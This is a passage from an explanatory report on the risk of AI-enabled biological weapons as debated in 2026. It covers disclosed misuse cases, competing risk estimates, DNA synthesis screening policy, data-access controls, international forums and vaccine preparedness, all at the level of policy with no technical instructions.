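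The cases are also the most notable ones, not a typical sample. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It sees the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern are evading its controls to do dual-use research, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

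Anthropic can observe only its own services, and it is more likely to notice people who break its rules on where they can be used. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country might attract less attention, and someone running a freely available model on their own computer would not appear in Anthropic's records. The number of cases found is therefore weak evidence of how many exist.

None of the five cases involved a terrorist group like KILL-9. They are more relevant to the argument in Munich about whether states, which usually have the expertise already, need AI for biological weapons. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The scientists in these cases already had expertise but still used American models that were closed to their region.

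## The dispute in 2026 over how likely such an attack is

The laboratory trials and disclosed cases of misuse do not settle how likely an attack like KILL-9's is, and judgements differ widely. In September 2026, a biologist who works on protein design with AI wrote that an attack killing millions was nothing to worry about for at least a few decades. A month later, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named biological weapons as his greatest concern about the misuse of AI.

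### The case for urgency

Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gave his warning in his annual speech on 13 October. He feared that terrorists would use AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he also said this had not yet happened. He was also concerned that fairly unsophisticated attackers might gain new abilities if governments failed to limit the technology effectively.

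MI5's access to secret intelligence is a good reason to take its director, McCallum, seriously, but it also makes his judgement hard to check. He said publicly that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, Reuters reported, but press accounts of the speech don't connect any of these cases with biology. He also called a terrorist attack "highly likely", but he was talking about terrorism in general.

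MI5 opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). It brings together security and technical specialists, including some from AISI. The centre may eventually give ministers a better-founded estimate of how likely such an attack is, though it probably won't give the public one.

The argument for acting now does not require an attack to be likely soon. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, a 2026 opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Steph Guerra calls for several layers of defence before AI's abilities in this area become "undeniably advanced" or someone demonstrates that they work. Defences such as new laws and vaccine factories take years to put in place, and the first clear proof of the danger might be an attack, so a government that waited for proof could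 act too late.

A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster, so there must be evidence that this one deserves priority. Guerra cites the bacteriophage research of August 2026. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, takes a middle position. It accepts that the research does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, but treats the design of complete viral genomes as significant in itself and concludes that no single safeguard will be enough.

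Others who see the matter as urgent worry more about weak defences than about new attackers. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, Kevin Esvelt (2026), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises the belief that better vaccines and drugs can protect the world from engineered pandemics. He argues that natural diseases evolve blindly, whereas a competent attacker can study the defences in advance. If he is right, the hope in NTI's report that faster medical countermeasures might deter attackers is much weaker than it looks.

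Esvelt's main example is the Soviet Union, which employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret weapons programme and continued it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. This shows that a government may pursue such weapons while denying it. It is less helpful for judging a group like KILL-9, because the programme's size suggests the work was very hard. Esvelt also discusses the recent death of a researcher at a Russian plague institute and sees a real chance that an engineered pathogen was responsible. But he also lists inaccurate reporting and safety failures as possible explanations, so the incident is weak evidence.

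AI industry leaders have joined the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, had signed an open letter in June calling for more safeguards against biological weapons made with AI. It also reported that almost every AI leader Axios asked in private named a deadly pathogen as the risk that worried them most. These leaders know their systems well, but few are biologists. They have mixed incentives too, since a warning can make a product sound powerful but can also invite regulation.

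### The sceptical case

Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, develops and evaluates AI systems for protein design and has designed viruses on a computer. In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw (2026) quotes long passages from a September 2026 essay by Wilke.

Wilke accepts that someone may one day cause harm with an agent designed by AI. He thinks it might kill a few thousand people, which he compares to what a bomb could do without any AI. But he disputes the likelihood of attacks that kill millions. A change that makes a virus more harmful in one respect tends to make it less harmful in another, and he argues that nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome these trade-offs. He considers it closer to religion than to science to believe that AI could work out the answers without a long and expensive series of experiments.

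This is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot could invent a catastrophic virus by reasoning alone. It also fits the bacteriophage research, in which most of the designs failed and only laboratory tests could identify the ones that worked. It applies less well to an attacker who can run experiments, as a government or a well-funded group might, especially with the automated laboratories that the Munich participants had in mind. Wilke's estimate of a few decades is therefore a forecast about the speed of research that does not follow from the trade-offs alone.

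Wilke also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than Covid-19. If he is right, NTI's toll of 60 million deaths is too high, since estimates of excess deaths put Covid-19's toll at about 20 million. But an attack as deadly as Covid-19 would still be one of the worst disasters in modern history, so his reassurance depends mainly on his belief that designing such a virus is "virtually impossible".

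Wilke and NTI agree more about what to do than about the danger. He recommends watching for new diseases, vaccinating people against known ones, studying new vaccines and antiviral drugs, and improving indoor air. NTI also wants better detection and faster vaccines. Most of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so governments could adopt them without first deciding who is right about AI.

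MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. In favour of this view, McCallum himself said that the outcome he feared had not occurred, and the Munich participants noted that police or intelligence agencies had stopped some earlier groups. An attacker would also have to get past several obstacles, so a weakness in one would not be enough.

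One reply is that some of these controls are weaker than they look. Scientific American reported that in 2025 Microsoft found a weakness in DNA suppliers' checks on orders, which companies had to fix with software updates. A defender of the present system could answer that the system worked, because researchers found the flaw and companies fixed it. But companies fixed it only because someone had looked for it, and because the checks are voluntary, some suppliers may not check orders at all.

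In *Regulate or die!*, Mark Honigsbaum (2026) asks whether the warnings about AI are overblown and compares them with the dispute over "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. The comparison is useful because both disputes are about research with real benefits and a small chance of disaster. It does not settle the question, because a lack of catastrophes so far would be likely whether the yearly risk was tiny or merely low.

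### What the survey of 272 researchers measured

The Axios article also reported a survey in which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 risks from AI. The respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent for AI's dangerous capabilities and also at 12 percent for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These figures are easy to misread as estimates of the chance of a biological attack.

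Neither category is specific to biology. Axios includes help with building chemical or biological weapons in a top-ranked category but does not give a separate figure for it. An event counts as a catastrophe if it causes either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so a severe cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

Both estimates of 12 percent assume that people try to reduce the risks. Without such efforts, each rises above 20 percent. The two figures cannot simply be added together, because one disaster could count towards both categories.

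The survey gives at most a rough upper limit on the chance of a catastrophic biological attack. If such an attack is one of several events within a category, it cannot be more likely than the category as a whole, so consistent respondents would put its chance at 12 percent or less, and possibly far less. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are much more relevant to the Munich scenario because the institute asked directly about epidemics caused by people.

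| | Survey reported by Axios | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A catastrophe within a broad category of AI risk | An epidemic caused by people |
| Period | By 2030 | The year 2028 |
| Threshold | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | More than 100,000 deaths |
| Median or reported estimate | 12 percent for each of two categories | 0.3 percent |

A risk of 0.3 percent a year adds up to about 1.2 percent over four years. Even the institute's higher, conditional estimate of 1.25 percent a year comes to about 5 percent. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, so the gap between them does not show that either group was wrong. But 12 percent is the wrong figure for the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic.

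The article's tone is also inconsistent. Axios wrote that the experts "aren't hedging" after it had called the deadly pathogen plausible but not likely, a view close to that of several Munich participants.

Some of the larger figures in the debate are about a different danger, that superintelligent AI will exterminate humanity. Honigsbaum mentions estimates of between 1 and 50 percent for the chance of this. A terrorist attack that killed 60 million people would fall far short of exterminating humanity.

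### Where the parties differ

The parties have seen much the same public evidence about AI but disagree, mostly about how to interpret it. Some of those who call the problem urgent do so for incompatible reasons.

McCallum's concern about unsophisticated attackers depends on AI replacing much of the hands-on training they lack. The laboratory trial with novices gives little support for this so far, although it used models from 2025. Esvelt's argument is about competent attackers, so it doesn't depend on AI helping beginners. Wilke mainly emphasizes gaps in scientific knowledge, which would hold back experts too. A trial that gave AI to trained scientists would test his view much better than another trial with novices.

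NTI calls harmful use of AI a plausible near-term risk, while Wilke expects no attack that kills millions for decades. Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, which is a reason to distrust long timelines. But laboratory experiments take time however quickly a model produces ideas, so the speed of automated experiments may be a better guide to this danger than how quickly companies release new models.

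A small share of malicious people is reassuring only while few people have the skills to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 10,000 people had the ability, the expected number of people both willing and able would be 0.01. If AI increased the number with the ability to ten million, the expected number would be ten.

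This calculation assumes that skill and intention are unrelated. But years of training probably discourage some dangerous people and give colleagues time to notice others, and AI could weaken that protection if it made the training unnecessary. There is little public evidence about intentions. MI5's cases involved AI and potential attackers, but the public accounts don't show that any involved biology. Anthropic's cases did involve biology, but with no known intention to attack. Google has also reported one user who tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon.

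People who agree on the probability of an attack can still disagree about what to do. Those who favour early action multiply a small chance by an enormous loss and conclude that the expected loss justifies considerable spending. Sceptics reply that guesses about very small probabilities are unreliable, and that a vivid, frightening story can draw money away from diseases that are killing people now.

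Better disease surveillance would also help in ordinary outbreaks, so even someone who thinks an attack very unlikely could support it. Restrictions on AI tools or scientific data hinder research and bring much less benefit if no attacker ever appears. They therefore need stronger evidence that the danger is real, and the estimate of an attack's probability matters most for them.

### Too much attention to the lone virus-maker

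Other critics accept that AI could help people cause mass harm but think the debate focuses on the wrong case. In a TIME article, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object that AI safety work treats a "lone wolf virus terrorist" as the most serious threat. They think this leaves too little attention for states and organised terrorist groups, and for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person.

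They point out that making a chemical weapon involves quite different steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model can help with a virus reveals little about whether it can help with nerve gas, and each danger needs its own tests. They also argue that someone who tries to use AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be practising for a biological one, and that companies that look only for signs of a pandemic would miss this early warning.

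NTI's scenario avoids part of the criticism because KILL-9 is an organised group, which is one of the threats that Hersman and Nelson consider neglected. The criticism applies more to the published experiments, since the main trials tested novices. The criticism about concentrating on pandemics does apply to NTI's exercises, since all five with the Munich conference involved a disease that spreads between people.

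One reason for that concentration is that a rare event can deserve more money than a common one if it would kill far more people. In an invented example, a chemical attack that would kill 500 people has a one in ten chance of happening each year, and a pandemic attack that would kill ten million has a one in 10,000 chance. The average yearly toll is 50 deaths for the chemical attack and 1,000 for the pandemic, though a low enough chance of a pandemic would reverse the order. This is no reason to ignore the more common attack, especially if testing for it is cheap.

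Hersman and Nelson mainly propose that governments and AI companies share what they know. Intelligence agencies have classified information about weapons and the people who seek them, and AI companies can see suspicious behaviour by their users, but neither has both kinds of information. Sharing it might also narrow the dispute over intentions, because officials could compare the behaviour companies notice with what intelligence agencies know about the same people.

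### Accidents as well as attacks

KILL-9 releases its virus on purpose, but a pandemic could also begin with an accident. According to the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026), accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI expands what biological researchers can do. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* similarly calls for more work on biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm, alongside biosecurity, which deals with deliberate misuse.

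GovAI notes that accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and secret weapons programmes. Esvelt recounts a Soviet example, a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the city of Aralsk that researchers later linked to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. The authorities hid the outbreak for decades.

AI could add to this risk by enabling more people to do more ambitious experiments. GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, which may work with dangerous materials without proper safety measures. The number of people who want to cause a pandemic is important in the dispute over terrorism, but it doesn't limit the number of accidents, because most gray zone actors mean no harm.

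Accidents and attacks also require partly different safeguards. Managed access, the measure the Munich group liked best, checks who a user is and why they want a tool, so a careless scientist with a good purpose would pass. Preventing accidents requires training, safe buildings and inspections, none of which was among the six measures the fictional commission compared. Good laboratory security would help with both problems, because it also makes theft and unauthorised access harder.

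The main uncertainty is how much AI will increase the danger. GovAI says that it "may" raise the total risk, but more experiments need not mean more accidents if AI also helps people plan them safely. GovAI acknowledges that accidents are usually less severe than the worst forms of misuse. The risk of accidents is a reason to discuss them alongside the attack scenario, which remains relevant. NTI itself built its 2020 exercise around an accident.

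### What governments believe about AI

On 24 September 2026, the day of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, NTI published *Trump-Xi Summit* by Nathan Paxton, a senior director in its biological programme. Paxton suggests that governments' perceptions of AI may drive the risk of biological weapons more than AI's actual capabilities do. His argument differs in emphasis from NTI's own Munich scenario.

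Paxton begins by asking why a state would want such weapons. They may be cheap and devastating, but they are slow and unpredictable, so their military value is not obvious. A state's interest in them depends on its wider aims and fears, which outsiders find hard to judge because biological tools have both civilian and military uses.

He then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders respond more to their beliefs about a rival than to the facts, and tend to assume the worst. American politicians and AI executives have called for the United States to keep its lead in AI and deny China the technology's gains. Some also describe future AI as powerful enough to threaten humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages might conclude that the United States wants a dangerous advantage, and suspicion about AI could spread to biological weapons. Each country might then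 take defensive steps that look threatening to the other, a problem known as the security dilemma.

This could happen even if Wilke is right about the limits of AI. A government that wrongly believed its rival could design new weapons might restart its own programme, with the usual risks of accidents and theft. Restrictions on AI tools would not remove that fear, and might increase it if a country saw them as an attempt to reserve the technology for others. Talks between governments, and ways to show that research is peaceful, would be more useful against this danger.

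Paxton offers a theory of how China could change its view of American intentions, but the public evidence he discusses, such as Anthropic's disclosures, is about researchers' actions rather than Chinese leaders' beliefs. If he is right that exaggerated ideas about AI can make governments more interested in biological weapons, publicity about NTI's scenario, in which an AI-made virus kills 60 million people, could add to that interest when readers mistake the scenario for a forecast.

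## Safeguards adopted and proposed since the report

In November 2026, the United States made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal research funding. This was the most concrete government action in the year after NTI's report, although screening was not among the report's four recommendations. NTI and its partners made most of the progress on those recommendations, and some of that work had begun before the report.

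| Field | Main development | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on safeguards | NTI's work on managed access and screening tools | Programme run by a nonprofit |
| National AI safety institutes | Biological testing by Britain's AISI | Government programme, older than the report |
| International platform | AIxBio Global Forum | Private forum with no legal powers |
| AI for defence | CEPI's use of AI to speed up vaccine development | Funded programme |
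| DNA screening, United States | Policy for federally funded research | Condition of funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| DNA screening, all US sales | Two bills in Congress | Proposal |
| DNA screening, United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024, with a law under consideration | Voluntary |
| DNA screening, European Union | EU-wide rules | Proposal |
| AI companies | White House Accord on Superintelligence | Voluntary commitment |
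| High-risk biological data | Five levels of protection | Proposal |

### Screening as a condition of US research funding

DNA synthesis screening protects the step where a digital design becomes physical material, a step the Munich participants considered especially important. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

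Severance and her colleague Jake Jordan describe the policy's main requirements in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen their orders, report those that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

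The main change from 2024 is that the government will check suppliers' screening systems. Suppliers used to vouch largely for themselves, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, will write the standards and test the systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

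Research institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

A future administration could revise the policy because it isn't a statute. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Senate bill, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) called the most significant policy development of the period it covered. Neither bill had passed by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills early in the term that begins in January 2027 and apply the combined law to every supplier, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would then have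 a year to issue binding rules.

An open letter from June 2026, reproduced by HEAL Security, asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Its supporters included the heads of the major AI companies, AI sceptics, safety organisations and prominent life scientists. Large American DNA companies also favour a law covering the whole market, which would impose the same costs on their competitors.

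Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attribute the momentum to this industry support, security concerns that both parties share, and biosecurity incidents. They also warn of deadlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. The companies' support makes a law easier to pass but also gives them more say over what it requires.

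### Screening in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public research funding and purchasing, and mandatory regulation. Britain has voluntary guidance. The United States has adopted a version of the funding and purchasing conditions, and the bills in Congress would move it to mandatory regulation.

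The UK government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The guidance is meant to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate research. The government has said that wider access to synthetic DNA might cause "a small increase in biosecurity risk".

In January 2026, the science department invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to present its analysis of the costs and benefits of screening, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering new legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to make companies establish that their customers were legitimate. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with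 the discussions, and the details of the plan could change.

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states must approve them before they become law.

American rules could affect companies elsewhere even without an international agreement. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet the US standard, and it may find it simpler to apply that standard to all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins think access to the American market could spread screening around the world. The effect would probably be weaker for companies that sell mainly in their own region.

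Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, find that adoption of screening is uneven, particularly between richer and poorer countries. They attribute this more to governments not yet having taken up the subject than to active opposition. If they are right, free software and technical help of the kind IBBIS provides could do a good deal to spread screening before any treaty or trade pressure.

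The philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify worrying orders correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants legitimate customers to be able to get genetic material cheaply and with little delay. Measurable goals like these let policies be judged by their results rather than by the number of new laws or signatories.

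### Research, testing and the AI companies

The first recommendation in NTI's report was a research programme on safeguards, and NTI has carried out parts of it itself. Yassif describes a standard for attaching information to AI-designed DNA sequences, so that a company asked to make a sequence can understand its intended function. NTI has also developed a new screening method and plans a platform to demonstrate managed access. These projects are far smaller than the programme Severance and colleagues had in mind.

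Managed access has also spread without regulation. NTI's spring 2026 scan found that more companies were offering biological design services online while keeping the underlying models and data private. According to the scan, this may make it harder for outside experts to learn what a private model can do, and governments need that information to decide which tools require stricter rules.

Severance and colleagues had also recommended that more countries set up AI safety institutes to run independent tests. AISI, the British institute, was already testing AI models' biological abilities when NTI published the report, so its work is an example of what they recommended rather than a result of it. The November policy also gives NIST new independent testing duties, but these cover screening systems and DNA suppliers, not AI models.

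AI companies set most of their biological safeguards in their own policies, such as the extra protections on their most capable models. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which covers biosecurity among other risks. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards.

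The accord is voluntary. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that it leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act. The companies know their own models best, which is an argument for this arrangement and was also the Munich participants' reason for letting developers lead. But the accord does not set a standard for each company to meet, and independent assessors need one to compare companies.

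### The campaign for managed access to biological data

Managed access to tools controls who can use a finished AI model. A campaign that gained attention in early 2026 calls for similar controls on training data, covering certain information about pathogens that could give future models dangerous abilities.

The campaign grew out of a 2025 conference marking 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on precautions for the new field of genetic engineering. After the conference, more than 100 researchers, including Yassif, endorsed a statement on AI and biosecurity. In February 2026, *Science* published *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), an article by twelve specialists that brought the proposal for graded protection of data to a much wider audience.

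The proposed system has five levels, with more protection for riskier data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares it to the treatment of sensitive health records and reports that most biological data would stay open. Only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse would need protection.

Axios also reported that the group of more than 100 researchers had endorsed this framework. Yassif describes the 2025 statement as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures, so someone could have signed it without a view on the five levels. The signatures are good evidence of concern about AI and biology, but weaker evidence of support for this framework.

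#### Why the Munich ratings do not settle the question

The Munich participants liked data controls least of the six safeguards they compared, but they had hardly discussed private or future data. The campaign mainly concerns the very large datasets that scientists will create over the next few years, and Yassif would not restrict information that is already public.

The best argument for starting early is that publication is hard to reverse. A government can tighten the rules for a laboratory or an online service later, but it cannot recall data that people around the world have already copied. If researchers restrict access at first and later find that the data are harmless, they can still release them after a delay.

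Supporters also see controls on data and tools as complementary. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes the *Science* article and the framework by Carter and Butchello as complementary approaches to the same problem. Yassif argues that protecting a model does less good if anyone can obtain the data behind it.

#### Arguments against

Yassif says it is still unclear whether data controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biological data. Narrow rules might miss important data, but broad ones would affect many scientists whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

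The Munich participants feared that restrictions would slow medical research, and that concern applies to new data as much as to old. A developer might give up on a vaccine tool because applying for the data is too much trouble, so the scheme would need quick decisions and public criteria.

A new outbreak would be the hardest case for a data scheme. Vaccine developers need information about a new pathogen immediately, just when officials may be most worried about who else has it. Developers began work on Covid-19 vaccines, for example, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The scheme would therefore need an emergency exception, agreed in advance, so that developers would not have to wait for a committee to meet during the outbreak.

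The campaign must also compete with a White House priority, the Genesis Mission, which was announced in late 2025 and aims to speed up research by training AI on huge scientific datasets. The two aims can coexist, since a government that pays for new data can set the terms of access before anyone collects it. But officials told mainly to move quickly may not want to spend time sorting data by risk.

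On balance, the case for managed access is much stronger for large new datasets built to train AI than for the ordinary data doctors and scientists share during an outbreak.

### The international forum and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Munich participants wanted an official international forum, and Severance and colleagues recommended a global platform. NTI had brought together more than 25 specialists and policymakers in 2024 for the first meeting of its AIxBio Global Forum. It now lists two working groups for the forum, one on biological design tools and the other on assessing risks and looking ahead. The second group's subject matches the report's call for regular scans for developments that could change the field, and NTI published two such scans in 2026.

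The forum's membership fills some of the gaps in the Munich group. Its publicly listed members include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind and experts from institutions in Nigeria, India, Jordan, Singapore and China. They also include James Diggans and Brian Tse, who both took part in the exercise, and Ryan Ritterson, who helped build the model that produced the exercise's death toll. The forum can issue statements and recommend policies, but no government has to follow them.

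In February 2026, NTI returned to the Munich Security Conference with a roundtable on the Biological Weapons Convention. According to NTI, participants said that reform was being held back by the treaty's small institutional support and its practice of deciding by consensus, which allows a single country to block a change. The group discussed using AI to help verify compliance, involving private companies more closely and making national activities more transparent.

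The roundtable produced ideas but no commitments. Its practical purpose was to prepare for the treaty's Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where member states can agree on changes. Participants in the 2025 exercise had favored a similar approach, preferring to improve existing arrangements rather than negotiate a new treaty.

In early autumn 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, Panjabi reports. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons however a state makes them, so a separate ban would add little unless it led governments to write clearer national laws or work with AI companies.

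### Layers of defence and agreed triggers

A month before Guerra called for layered defence in September 2026, the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) set out a detailed American plan of that kind. Elizabeth Cameron, one of the Munich participants, contributed to the report.

The Harvard report discusses how to prevent an attack, detect an outbreak, identify who caused it, respond, and recover. Its prevention chapter covers general AI models, biological tools, data and DNA synthesis. The report treats resilience as a deterrent, because an attack achieves less against a country that can withstand it. It also treats the ability to identify the attacker as a deterrent.

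Panjabi is more concerned with when to act. In 2023, while he was at the White House, he learned that bird flu had infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village and that the daughter had died. The national security adviser asked whether to tell President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already defined an emergency as sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual and decided to wait.

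He wants similar rules for AI, with a response attached to each warning sign:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert | Independent tests of AI models before release |
| An AI-generated sequence of concern reaches a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory | Tools that mark and trace the output of biological design systems |
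| AI substantially reduces the practical experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-access laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Panjabi's proposal is more specific than the "red lines" the Munich participants discussed, because it pairs each sign with an action. All three signs also concern what people can do with AI in the physical world, so a high score on a written test would not be enough to trigger an action.

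But some of the responses would have to be in place before the warning signs appeared. An AI-generated sequence would be hard to recognise without tools to trace it, and independent tests may be the only way to discover that novices are succeeding. It therefore makes more sense to introduce these measures first and use the warning signs to decide when to tighten them. His example from Cambodia supports this reading, since his team could rule out an emergency only because hospitals were already collecting data.

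### Defending against known viruses

Jason Kaelber works on AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), he seeks a position between those who expect AI to invent an unstoppable virus and those who dismiss the risk. He argues that AI cannot create an entirely new kind of virus and that attackers would still need physical supplies. He concludes that the near-term danger resembles those of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and that the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

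AI would also have a clear role in such a defence, because Kaelber expects biological AI to produce cures before it causes harm. He doubts that slowing down the most advanced chatbots would help as much against biological threats as against cyberattacks, because in biology, specialised tools matter more than chatbots.

Kaelber's argument depends on AI-designed viruses staying reasonably close to known ones. Esvelt would probably consider that too optimistic, because he thinks a competent attacker could study the defences in advance. If it is too optimistic, preparations for known viruses would still be worth having, but they would protect against less of the danger than Kaelber expects.

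### Vaccines in 100 days

CEPI wants to be ready for unfamiliar diseases too. Its 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have endorsed, is a political goal with no legal force. Vaccine planners in the past usually concentrated on a list of priority pathogens, but CEPI now emphasises methods and factories that developers can quickly adapt to whatever pathogen appears. The two approaches overlap, because experience with a known virus often helps with its relatives.

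In June 2026, CEPI, RAND and the Brown Pandemic Center ran a tabletop exercise called "The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure" at the Global Health Security Conference in Malaysia. Senior defence and health officials from four continents responded to a new pathogen of unknown origin that appeared on a docked naval ship and at a music festival in the same port city. The exercise focused on what military and civilian organisations should build together before a crisis to have vaccines and treatments within 100 days.

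*New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) reports that participants from both sides gave top priority to joint, lasting investment in medical countermeasures, including rapid design tools, adaptable vaccine technologies and money for production before anyone knows whether a product works. Participants also wanted armed forces and civilian agencies to agree in advance on how to share supplies, staff and data.

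They considered fair access a condition of success and asked for vaccines that need only one dose, less refrigeration and no needles. These features would matter a great deal in a pandemic like the one in NTI's exercise, where poorer countries have the worst shortages. Only a trial of real development and production could show whether 100 days is achievable.

In *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, written after the 2026 Munich conference, the chief executive of the vaccine alliance Gavi proposes regular exercises, AI systems that detect and predict outbreaks, and a permanent arrangement for researchers, regulators and manufacturers to plan together. The main obstacle to these measures may be money. She also writes that AI has "radically lowered the barrier" to engineered weapons. Published laboratory trials do not support a claim that strong, but her proposals do not depend on it.

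Gavi already has a First Response Fund, which helped deliver mpox vaccines quickly in Africa. But an engineered pandemic would require far more money, and donors are cutting foreign aid while spending more on their armed forces. CEPI is trying to involve defence ministries partly in response to this shift. Hebbeler and colleagues published their appeal as NATO leaders met in Ankara, and argued that vaccines protect soldiers as well as civilians.
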